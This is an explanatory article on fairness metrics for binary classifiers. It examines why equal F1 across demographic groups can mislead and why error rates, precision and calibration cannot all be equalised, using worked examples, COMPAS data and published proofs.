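# Equal F1 and equal error rates across demographic groups as a fairness target

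## What are error rates and F1, and why would anyone equalise them across groups?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and honest benefit claims, faked and genuine faces, or patients with and without glaucoma. Nearly every classifier makes mistakes, and it may make more mistakes, or more of one kind, for some people than for others. Researchers and auditors therefore often judge its fairness by comparing its mistakes across groups that differ in race, sex, age or nationality. Some compare the rates of particular errors, while others compare a summary score such as F1, which combines two kinds of error into one number. In both cases the target is a difference at or near zero, though reaching it may or may not help the worse-served group.

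### Counting the mistakes

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a direct yes or no. The score rises with the estimated likelihood that the case belongs to the positive class, which is the class the program is meant to find. Somebody sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a positive decision. A positive decision isn't necessarily favourable; in a fraud model, it means suspicion. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who belong to the positive class but also wrongly flags more of those who don't, so choosing a threshold means trading one kind of error against the other.

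Take a city that wants to give cash to children who would otherwise leave school early, an example from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. Suppose one group contains 1,000 children, of whom 500 would leave (a round figure, for easy arithmetic). The model flags 80 per cent of those 500, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The four possible outcomes make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

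| | Would leave school (500) | Would stay (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (450) | 400 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged (550) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 450 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual metrics are fractions of these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | (TP + FN) / all | 0.5 | share of the group that truly belongs to the positive class |
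| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.8 | share of the leavers whom the model flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.2 | share of the leavers whom it misses |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.1 | share of the stayers whom it wrongly flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.889 | share of the flagged who really are leavers |
| Rate of positive decisions | (TP + FP) / all | 0.45 | share of the group that the model flags |
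| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.85 | share of all decisions that are right |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.842 | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. A model with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the leavers has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the result depends on which class is labelled "positive". If staying at school were the positive class, the same table would give an F1 of 0.857. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.850, and it works with any number of classes.

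A parity gap is the difference in one of these metrics between groups, and parity means a gap of zero or within a stated tolerance. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* works through an invented hiring dataset, in which a model recommends whom to hire. Its published rates are enough to recover the underlying counts, and from those the F1 for each group:

| | Women (444) | Men (654) | Non-binary (102) | Largest gap |
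|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | 0.149 | 0.226 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| False positive rate | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| False negative rate | 0.261 | 0.189 | 0.357 | 0.168 |
| Precision | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.045 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 |

Most common fairness criteria require one or two of these gaps to be zero. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions. Equal opportunity means equal recall, and equalised odds means equal recall and an equal false positive rate. Predictive parity means equal precision. Calibration within groups concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. Among people in any group who receive a score of r, a share r should turn out positive. Another option is to measure worst-group performance instead of gaps. This is the result for the group the model serves least well, which for F1 in this table is 0.720.

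The hiring model comes close to predictive parity but misses equal opportunity by a wide margin. It rejects 36 per cent of the suitable non-binary applicants and under a fifth of the suitable men. The first figure is based on only 14 applicants in the test data, of whom the model rejects five. If it had rejected four, the rate would have been 29 per cent.

### The same status, the same risk

A wrongful flag can lead to a family being investigated, and a missed need can leave a child without money meant for her. Every method of prediction will make some mistakes like these, so the moral argument for equal error rates is about how they are distributed across groups.

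Loi and colleagues imagine two cases. In one, courts convict 30 per cent of innocent Black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men. In the other, a welfare system reaches 80 per cent of the boys who need help and 70 per cent of the girls who need it. In both cases, people who are alike in the one respect that should decide their treatment face risks that differ by race or sex. Most readers will find this intuitively unfair. They argue that it still seems unfair after we learn that race or sex is not the cause, provided that the real cause is reliably correlated with race or sex.

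They use this to build a principle called fair equality of chances. Applying it requires specifying what justifies unequal treatment in the case at hand (J), such as need, guilt or merit, what the benefit or harm is (U), and which groups matter socially (g). A procedure is fair only if E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for all groups g and g′ and every value j of J. This means that equally deserving people can expect the same benefit or harm, whatever their group. Because the principle covers only socially important groups, it leaves out some unjust treatment. For example, a court that acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even ones treats some of them unjustly, but its errors don't accumulate on people whose group already matters elsewhere in their lives.

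In the school example, the benefit is the grant and the justification is that the child would otherwise leave. With these terms, the principle is exactly equalised odds. Among children who would otherwise leave, the chance of a grant must be the same for every race, and the same must hold among children who would have stayed anyway. A second group of 1,000 with the same need but a recall of 0.7 would contain 150 overlooked children, compared with 100 in the first, and the complaint is about the extra 50.

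The derivation requires a true label that records what really justifies the benefit, without bias against either group. Loi and colleagues concede that such a label may never be available. This large concession doesn't undermine the principle, but it makes it uncertain how often a measured error rate is the quantity the principle is about.

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that error rates bear more directly on fairness than precision does. Equal precision means that a flag is equally trustworthy whoever receives it. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending that many American states have used, was about which of these two measures to equalise. Hellman imagines a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because the consequences of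 being wrong differ even though her belief is the same. On this view, precision bears on how far to believe a flag, while error rates bear on what to do with it, and fairness is mostly about what people do to one another. However, Hellman only partly supports equalised odds. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and she treats a difference in that ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness and look into the data, not as proof.

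### Equalised odds

The formal criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's decision and A the group. Equalised odds holds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. With two outcomes and two groups this comes to

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The y = 1 condition equalises recall, and the y = 0 condition equalises the false positive rate. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 condition. Hardt and colleagues were considering settings where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan in every group, but the criterion doesn't restrict how lenders treat people who would default.

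"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argued against demographic parity, then a common formal definition of non-discrimination. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the approval rates match. When repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which equalised odds always permits, because a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve a larger share of one group.

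Hardt and colleagues also argued that equalised odds gives decision makers a reason to gather better data. Suppose a bank predicts repayment well for the majority but badly for a minority on which it holds little data. Ordinarily, the minority's creditworthy applicants bear the consequences of the bank's ignorance. Under equalised odds, the bank can't predict more accurately for the majority than it can for the minority (the paper includes a method for adjusting a finished model to comply), so its ignorance now costs it money. This shifts the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. How much good that does depends on whether better data exist and cost the bank less than the accuracy it gives up. If they don't, the bank keeps using a less accurate model.

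The 2016 paper also describes a limit of the criterion. One score might combine a person's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. Another might use only wealth, in a setting where wealth alone determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ by race. Many people would object to the first score but accept the second. Hardt and colleagues construct a pair of this kind in which outcomes, scores and group membership have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores violate equalised odds, and no test that uses only those three variables can distinguish them.

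### Performance parity, and how F1 came into it

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a Python library for measuring fairness, distinguishes allocation harms, which concern the distribution of opportunities and resources, from quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for one group than for another. In much of language, speech and image research, nobody is granted or refused anything, and the concern is quality of service, as when a speech recogniser transcribes some accents badly or a phone fails to recognise its owner's face. Performance parity is the ideal that such systems should work equally well for everybody, by whatever performance measure the field already uses.

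Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, describe system performance as the main resource that language technology has to share out. They report some consensus in their field that fairness is best judged by performance parity on standard metrics. They say the field took its definition of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, under which performance should be equal except where equality worsens the position of the least advantaged. That exception does not rule out levelling down, which means reaching parity by making the better-served group worse off while leaving the worse-served group no better or worse off, because the position of the least advantaged does not worsen.

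F1 or macro-F1 was already the standard metric for many classification tasks in language research, so researchers who wanted to check for fairness computed it for each group and subtracted one score from the other. The practice was established by 2021, when *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, a comparison of existing fairness metrics, listed an "F1 Difference" for two groups and an F1-based "Disparity Score" alongside metrics built on false positive rates.

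*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a legal benchmark, defines a fair classifier as one with similar performance across all groups, and explicitly contrasts this with equalised odds. It rejects treating groups as equal when each has the same share of the training data, arguing that what matters to people in legal proceedings is that each group gets whatever it needs to reach similar performance. The benchmark contains court decisions from four jurisdictions, including about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the model must predict which articles of the human rights convention a state violated, if any. Because this task has ten articles and a "no violation" option, there is no single kind of wrongful flag to count, so one overall score per group is convenient.

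F1 is convenient, but a gap in F1 between groups does not show whether the lower-scoring group is treated better or worse than it deserves. Hellman gives the example of a professor whose mostly multiple-choice exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We cannot tell whether she has wronged the men without knowing whether the exam gives them lower or higher marks than they deserve. Similarly, a group's F1 can fall because the model misses more cases or because it wrongly flags more people, and in a fraud model a missed case benefits the person concerned while a wrongful flag harms them.

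Researchers still report both kinds of comparison, sometimes side by side. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), the most common practice in speech technology is to list performance for each group without combining the figures into a single measure of disparity. *HALF* (2025), a fairness evaluation for large language models, reuses the human rights cases and scores each model on the standard deviation of macro-F1 across groups, defined by the state accused and by the applicant's gender and age. *FairReL* (2026), a method for detecting deepfakes, compares error rates. Real faces vastly outnumber fakes in use, and the harmful mistake is to label a real face as fake, so its main fairness metric adds up how far the false positive rate of each of six gender and race groups departs from the overall rate. *EQPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason about clinical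 cases, measures gaps between demographic groups in recall, false positive rate, precision, accuracy and F1. A perfectly fair model by those metrics would have no gap on any of the five.

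## What does a gap in F1 between two groups measure?

A model can have the same false positive and false negative rates in two groups and still have a much lower F1 in one of them, because F1 also depends on the base rate, which often differs between groups.

### The base rate inside F1

Take a group of n people with base rate π. The model finds a share TPR of the nπ people who belong to the positive class, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the n(1 − π) people who don't. The counts are therefore

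TP = nπ·TPR, FN = nπ·(1 − TPR), FP = n(1 − π)·FPR.

Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and dividing top and bottom by nπ gives

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + ((1 − π)/π)·FPR).

The last term in the denominator is the number of false positives per member of the positive class. When that class is rare, (1 − π)/π is large, so even a low false positive rate produces many false positives for each member.

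The 1,000 children in the school example, 500 of whom would leave, are the high-need group. A second, low-need group also has 1,000 children, of whom 100 would leave. The model has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups.

| | High-need group | Low-need group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| True negatives | 450 | 810 |
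| Precision | 0.889 | 0.471 |
| F1, with leaving as the positive class | 0.842 | 0.593 |
| F1, with staying as the positive class | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.850 | 0.765 |

Equalised odds holds here, but F1 differs by 0.25 between the groups. The whole difference comes from precision. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that precision generally differs between groups when their error rates are equal but their base rates are not.

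The gap does carry some information. More than half of the grants in the low-need group go to children who would have stayed anyway, which a city watching its budget would want to know. But this describes the list of flagged children and is not evidence that the model treats similar children differently.

Closing the F1 gap would make the two groups' error rates differ. If recall stays at 0.8, the low-need group reaches an F1 of 0.842 only when its wrongful flags fall from 90 to 10, giving it a false positive rate of 0.011, compared with 0.1 in the other group. A developer who couldn't manage that might instead lower the high-need group's F1 to 0.593, for example by missing 268 of its 500 leavers rather than 100, which wouldn't benefit anyone in the low-need group.

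The baseline for judging an F1 score also depends on the base rate, π. A model that has no information about individual children maximizes F1 by flagging all of them, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.667 in the high-need group and 0.182 in the low-need group, so a model with no skill would show a gap of 0.485. *Evaluation* (2020) lists the failure to correct for chance as one of the main faults of recall, precision and the F-measure (the family of scores that includes F1).

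One remedy is to even out the base rates before comparing F1 scores. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. They paired each patient who developed diabetes with a demographically similar patient who didn't, so that cases and controls would be about equally common in every group. The resulting F1 scores are easier to compare, but they no longer describe how the model would perform in a hospital where most patients don't have diabetes. Anyone who knows both error rates can get a similar result without matching by entering the same π for every group in the formula above. The gap then vanishes if the error rates are equal, but it would be simpler to compare the error rates directly.

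### Equal F1 with different errors

Dividing the top and bottom of F1 by 2TP gives another useful form:

F1 = 1 / (1 + (FP + FN) / 2TP).

Equal F1 therefore means only that the groups have the same ratio of total errors to true positives. The groups can still differ in how those errors divide into wrongful flags and misses.

Suppose a fraud model correctly flags 80 fraudulent claims in each of two neighbourhoods. In Northside it also flags 20 honest claimants and misses no fraud. In Southside it flags no honest claimants but misses 20 fraudulent claims. F1 is 160/180, or 0.889, in both neighbourhoods, so the gap in F1 is zero even though all the honest claimants flagged for investigation are in Northside.

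The base rates in that example differ slightly, but the same thing can happen when they are equal. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, construct several sets of results for 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650. Another has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. Both have an F1 of 0.769. The second classifier finds 85 more of the positives but wrongly flags 136 more of the negatives, and these differences offset each other in F1. If these were results for two demographic groups, an auditor who looked only at F1 would see no gap, although a negative case in the second group would be about twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

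### The choice of positive class

Suppose the city adds 10,000 children from secure families to the low-need group, and the model correctly leaves them all unflagged. The group's false positive rate drops from 0.1 to 0.008, but its F1 stays at 0.593 because F1 leaves out true negatives. (The base rate also drops, and the two changes cancel in the formula.) Leaving out true negatives can be an advantage, since nobody can raise a group's F1 by padding the test data with easy ones. The drawback is that F1 ignores correct decisions not to flag someone, even though these are what matter most to honest claimants when a model screens for fraud.

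Swapping the positive class can reverse a gap in F1. The low-need group's F1 is 0.25 lower than the other group's when leaving is the positive class, but 0.08 higher when staying is. An auditor would therefore call a different group disadvantaged, even though the decisions and error rates are the same. Lipton and colleagues note that the F1 scores under the two choices can be arbitrarily far apart, and that this is a particular problem when both kinds of error are serious, as in classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

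Macro-F1 avoids the choice, and on that measure the low-need group is behind by 0.085. But an average over classes can depend heavily on the rarest one. Lipton and colleagues describe two labels, one that applies to half of all items and one that applies to a tenth. A program that guesses has an expected F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, for a macro-F1 of 0.42. Predicting the common label perfectly raises the average only to 0.59, while predicting the rare label perfectly raises it above 0.8. In tests with many labels, a few people can produce a gap. With eleven labels, as in the human rights cases in FairLex, a label with two cases in a group's test data can move that group's macro-F1 by up to 0.09, depending on whether the model gets those two cases right.

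### Thresholds that maximise F1

Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes F1. Lipton and colleagues showed that, for calibrated scores, this threshold is half of the maximum F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of people who truly belong to the positive class plus the number the model flags. Flagging one more person, whose chance of being a true positive is s, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. F1 is therefore highest when the developer flags people from the highest score down and stops at s = F1/2. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5.

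Groups with different maximum F1 scores need different thresholds to reach them. If 0.842 and 0.593 were the best F1 scores attainable in the two school groups, the thresholds would be 0.42 and 0.30. A child with a 35 per cent chance of leaving would then get a grant in the low-need group but be refused one in the high-need group, which would be hard to justify to the refused child's parents. A single threshold avoids this problem but leaves at least one group below its maximum, so part of the F1 gap may reflect the choice of threshold rather than how well the model distinguishes children who will leave from those who will stay.

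The rule also works badly for labels the model can barely predict. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to assign subject headings to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853, then set the thresholds to maximise macro-F1. For some rare headings the best attainable F1 was close to zero, so the best threshold was too. The model then assigned the heading "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles, with no visible effect on the overall score.

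In practice, developers search for the best threshold by trial on labelled data, which adds another source of error in small groups. If the score is uninformative and there are fewer than about (1 − π)/π² labelled cases, where π is the base rate, the search has a constant chance of settling on a threshold that is much too high. This limit is 90 cases at a base rate of 10 per cent and 9,900 at 1 per cent.

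### Noise in small groups

Everything so far has treated F1 as if it were known exactly. In reality an auditor calculates it from a sample, and the sample for a minority group is often tiny. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, give an approximate variance for the measured score:

Var(F1) ≈ F1·(1 − F1)·(2 − F1)² / 2ν, where ν = TP + FP + FN.

True negatives don't count towards ν, so a group can have many members and still provide very little information about F1. The hiring dataset has 102 non-binary applicants, but the model correctly recommended 9, wrongly recommended 2 and missed 5, so ν is only 16. The F1 of 0.720 has a standard error of 0.10, and the usual 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.52 to 0.92. A Wilson interval, which Lam and colleagues found more reliable, runs from 0.50 to 0.87.

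For men, ν is 176 and F1 is 0.811, with a standard error of 0.025. Their F1 is 0.091 higher than that of non-binary applicants, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.11 to 0.30. These data are compatible with a model that serves non-binary applicants far worse than men or somewhat better.

The low-need school group, with 100 real positives among its 1,000 children, would still have an uncertainty of about 0.07 either way. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) calculated that estimating a recall of 0.8 to within 0.05 either way, at 95 per cent confidence, takes 243 people who truly belong to the positive class. At a base rate of 10 per cent, researchers would have to label about 2,430 people in that group alone. They need more if many texts come from the same few authors. With 30 texts per author and a modest correlation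 of 0.1 between the results for texts by the same person, Anglin's formula makes the interval about twice as wide.

Bootstrapping, the most common way of getting an interval for F1, tends to understate the uncertainty when samples are small. It draws new samples from the test data with replacement, recalculates F1 for each and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Anglin simulated this with a base rate of 10 per cent. For samples of 30 to 100 cases, the 95 per cent interval rarely contained the true F1 even 90 per cent of the time, and it often fell short for samples of 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling almost entirely fixed the problem. In an informal search of psychology articles on large language models that gave performance metrics, Anglin found that fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty.

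Comparing many groups adds an upward bias as well as noise. The largest gap is the highest measured score minus the lowest, and sampling error is likely to have raised the highest and lowered the lowest. For example, if ten groups all have a true F1 of 0.8 and each has 46 cases that count towards ν, each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. Although the true gap is zero, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 0.15 if the scores are roughly normally distributed, compared with 0.06 for only two such groups.

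Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects every common summary of group differences they examined, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the variance across groups. When they divided 5,000 simulated people equally among more and more groups, the bias grew. An auditor could easily conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups. For the variance, the bias equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so the auditor can subtract it. Bootstrap samples add more noise, which needs a second correction.

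The corrections can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without correction, the intervals for variation in recall across race and age groups excluded zero, which looked like firm evidence of disparity. With the double correction, they included zero, which leaves open whether recall differed. Retraining a model to remove a gap that isn't there may reduce its accuracy for everyone. Dropping the small groups from the audit removes much of the noise, but then nobody checks how the model treats them.

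### The case against F1, and the reply

Statisticians and computer scientists have objected to F1 for years, mostly without fairness in mind. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls it "based on a mistake" and describes language programs whose developers had raised their scores by making them cruder. The word "water" is a noun about 90 per cent of the time, so a program that always guesses noun has perfect recall and 90 per cent precision on nouns. Its F1 is 0.95, yet it never recognises the verb. A more principled program could easily score lower. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports a similar result from a simulation in which the correct risk model was known. That model had an F1 of 0.500, while one of the incorrect models reached 0.563 despite predicting risk worse, on other measures, than a model that ignores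 all differences between patients.

The objection that bears most directly on group comparisons comes from Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*. They showed that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which recall has the weight

p = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN).

This weight depends on the results. They argue that the classifier's purpose, not the output of the method being tested, should determine how much recall matters relative to precision. In the school example, the weight on recall is 0.53 for the high-need group and 0.37 for the low-need group, so the two F1 scores are averages with different weights. The F1-maximising thresholds of 0.42 and 0.30 also show that the standard differs between the groups, even if one does not read the harmonic mean as a weighted ordinary mean.

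Hand and Christen compared methods on the same data. In a footnote they add that the weights also vary between datasets, but that comparing linkage results across datasets is generally not meaningful anyway. A gap in F1 between groups is a comparison across datasets, since each group is its own dataset. Their remedy for methods also works for groups in at least one case. If the model flags as many people in each group as truly belong to the positive class, false positives equal false negatives. Recall, precision and F1 are then equal within each group, so a gap in F1 is a gap in recall.

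Christen and colleagues add that F1, unlike precision or recall, does not estimate any probability. They suggest F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN) as a number that is easier to interpret. In the school example, F* is the share of correctly flagged leavers among all children who would leave or were flagged, which is 0.727 in the high-need group and 0.421 in the low-need group. F* is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks classifiers in the same order and depends on the base rate in the same way.

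In F1's defence, it was designed for a different job and does that job reasonably well. It comes from information retrieval, where somebody searches a large collection for a few relevant documents and doesn't care how many irrelevant ones the program correctly ignored. Hand and Christen describe a similar situation in record linkage, the task of finding records in two databases that refer to the same person. Two databases of 10,000 people contain at most 10,000 true matches among 100 million possible pairs, so a program that never declares a match is at least 99.99 per cent accurate, but it finds none of the matches and its F1 is zero. Even Powers concedes that the measure is "not unreasonable" if only one class is of interest.

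This defence of F1 is good for search engines but poor for F1 parity in decisions about people, where the negatives are also people. Christen and colleagues give the example of cancer screening, where patients without cancer have a strong interest in a correct result. They recommend considering F1 only when there is clear evidence that errors on one of the classes are irrelevant, and even then reporting precision and recall alongside it.

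### Metrics that disagree about the same model

The choice among F1, precision and the error rates matters partly because the worst-served group can differ depending on which one is used. In the hiring model, non-binary applicants have the lowest F1 and recall of the three groups, but also the highest precision and the lowest false positive rate. With only 14 suitable applicants in that group, the pattern could be due to chance, but it is arithmetically possible in larger samples too.

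Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, measured such conflicts in two existing face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. Alsayed computed accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates for four groups at several thresholds, then used an index to combine the differences between metrics in their values and in their rankings of the groups. Zero on the index means full agreement. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

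These figures are weak evidence, partly because Alsayed grouped people by the first letters of their names, not by demographic characteristics. The index is also flawed, because its published definition compares accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. In the results that Alsayed lists for the four groups at one threshold, all three metrics rank the groups in the same order from best to worst, yet the index as defined comes to about 0.91. With accuracy reversed, it comes to 0.02. A more convincing sign of disagreement is that, as the threshold rose, the accuracy gap fell from about 0.17 to 0.07 while the gap in false negative rates stayed low and fairly stable.

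Grazioso and colleagues found another source of conflict in decisions with more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers or levels of urgency in a hospital. Auditors often reduce these decisions to yes-or-no questions that compare each outcome with all the others combined. The measured disparities then differ from those in the original decision, because combining outcomes can hide differences among them. Macro-F1 uses the same reduction, scoring each class against the rest. If a hospital's model wrongly sends one group's urgent patients to the routine queue and another group's urgent patients home, the F1 score for the urgent class can be the same in both groups.

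## Why can error rates, precision and F1 not all be equal at once?

The conflict between fairness metrics became a public controversy in 2016, when critics of the COMPAS risk score compared its error rates between two groups of defendants and its maker compared its precision. Within a year, several researchers had proved that no imperfect score could make both equal across the groups, because one group was rearrested more often than the other.

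### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, which courts use in decisions such as setting bail. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The F1 scores below are calculated from counts in its companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated any higher score as a flag.

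| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| Precision | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| F1, with reoffending as the positive class | 0.672 | 0.555 |
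| F1, with not reoffending as the positive class | 0.597 | 0.738 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.634 | 0.646 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. White defendants therefore benefited from the differences in both error rates.

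Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the proper test was predictive parity, and that COMPAS passed it because a flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. In ProPublica's own counts, the difference in precision is 0.038, which is not quite statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset contains too many reoffenders, which raises the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The precision figures in the table are therefore too high. The error rates hardly change, because each is a share of reoffenders alone or of non-reoffenders alone, so the complaint about them stands.

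### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if a score has equal precision in two groups with different base rates, at least one of its error rates must differ. In terms of the base rate π, the number of false positives per true positive is

(1 − precision)/precision = (1 − π)·FPR / (π·TPR),

and rearranging gives

FPR = (π/(1 − π)) · ((1 − precision)/precision) · TPR.

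The first factor is the odds that a member of the group belongs to the positive class. If two groups have the same precision and recall, the other two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates are proportional to these odds. In the Broward data, the odds of reoffending are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so a score with the same precision and recall for both groups would wrongly flag Black non-reoffenders 1.63 times as often as white ones.

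The actual ratio was 1.91, which the identity splits into factors of 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the higher recall for Black defendants, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for them. So the mathematics made some imbalance unavoidable, but not this particular one. A score with equal precision could have had equal false positive rates if its recall had been 1.63 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants.

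Chouldechova found that the error rates were still far apart when only scores above 7 were flagged, as some critics of ProPublica's lower cutoff had proposed. She also considered a simple sentencing rule that adds a fixed period for anyone rated high risk. Under that rule, the average extra penalty for Black non-reoffenders, compared with white ones, is the added period multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added a year, the difference would be about two and a half months.

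Precision and both error rates can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the model wrongly flags nobody, so that its precision is 1 in both groups. In the second case, the model may still miss some positives, as long as it misses the same share in each group, though writers usually describe this case as perfect prediction. If base rates differ and unflagged people must also be equally likely to be true negatives in both groups, only a perfect model meets all the conditions.

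### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the negative class: people who truly belong to the negative class have the same average score in each group.
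- Balance for the positive class: people who truly belong to the positive class have the same average score in each group.

Without calibration, a judge would have reason to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. The two balance conditions extend equalised odds to scores, and are exactly equalised odds when the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. If ten children have a score of 0.3 and the scores are calibrated, three of them will leave school, and their ten scores also add up to three. The same holds for every other score, so the average score in a group must equal its base rate π. Let x be the average score of the negative class and y the average score of the positive class. Then

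(1 − π)x + πy = π, which gives x = (π/(1 − π))·(1 − y).

Balance requires x, the average score of children who would stay, and y, the average score of children who would leave, to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the calibration equation describes a different line for each group, and the two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, suppose the children who would leave have an average score of 0.7 in both school groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.1. Calibration then requires the children who would stay to have an average score of 0.3 in the high-need group and 0.033 in the low-need group.

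The same odds appear in both results, but neither theorem restates the other. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can have unequal precision across groups at a given threshold. Precision averages over everyone above the threshold, and one group may have more people just above it.

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, whether or not the method uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies to human decision makers too, so a court can't avoid it by replacing the software with a judge's estimates. They also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

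Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy one balance condition, or one weighted combination of the two, but the method is unattractive. If nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the best option is to withhold information about the other group by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. Suppose leavers average 0.7 in the high-need group and 0.6 in the low-need group. To equalise these averages, the city would have to give half of the high-need children their group's base rate of 0.5, whatever it knew about them. If the low-need leavers averaged less than 0.5, no amount of withholding would be enough. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to aim for a weakened form of both.

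### The same argument for F1

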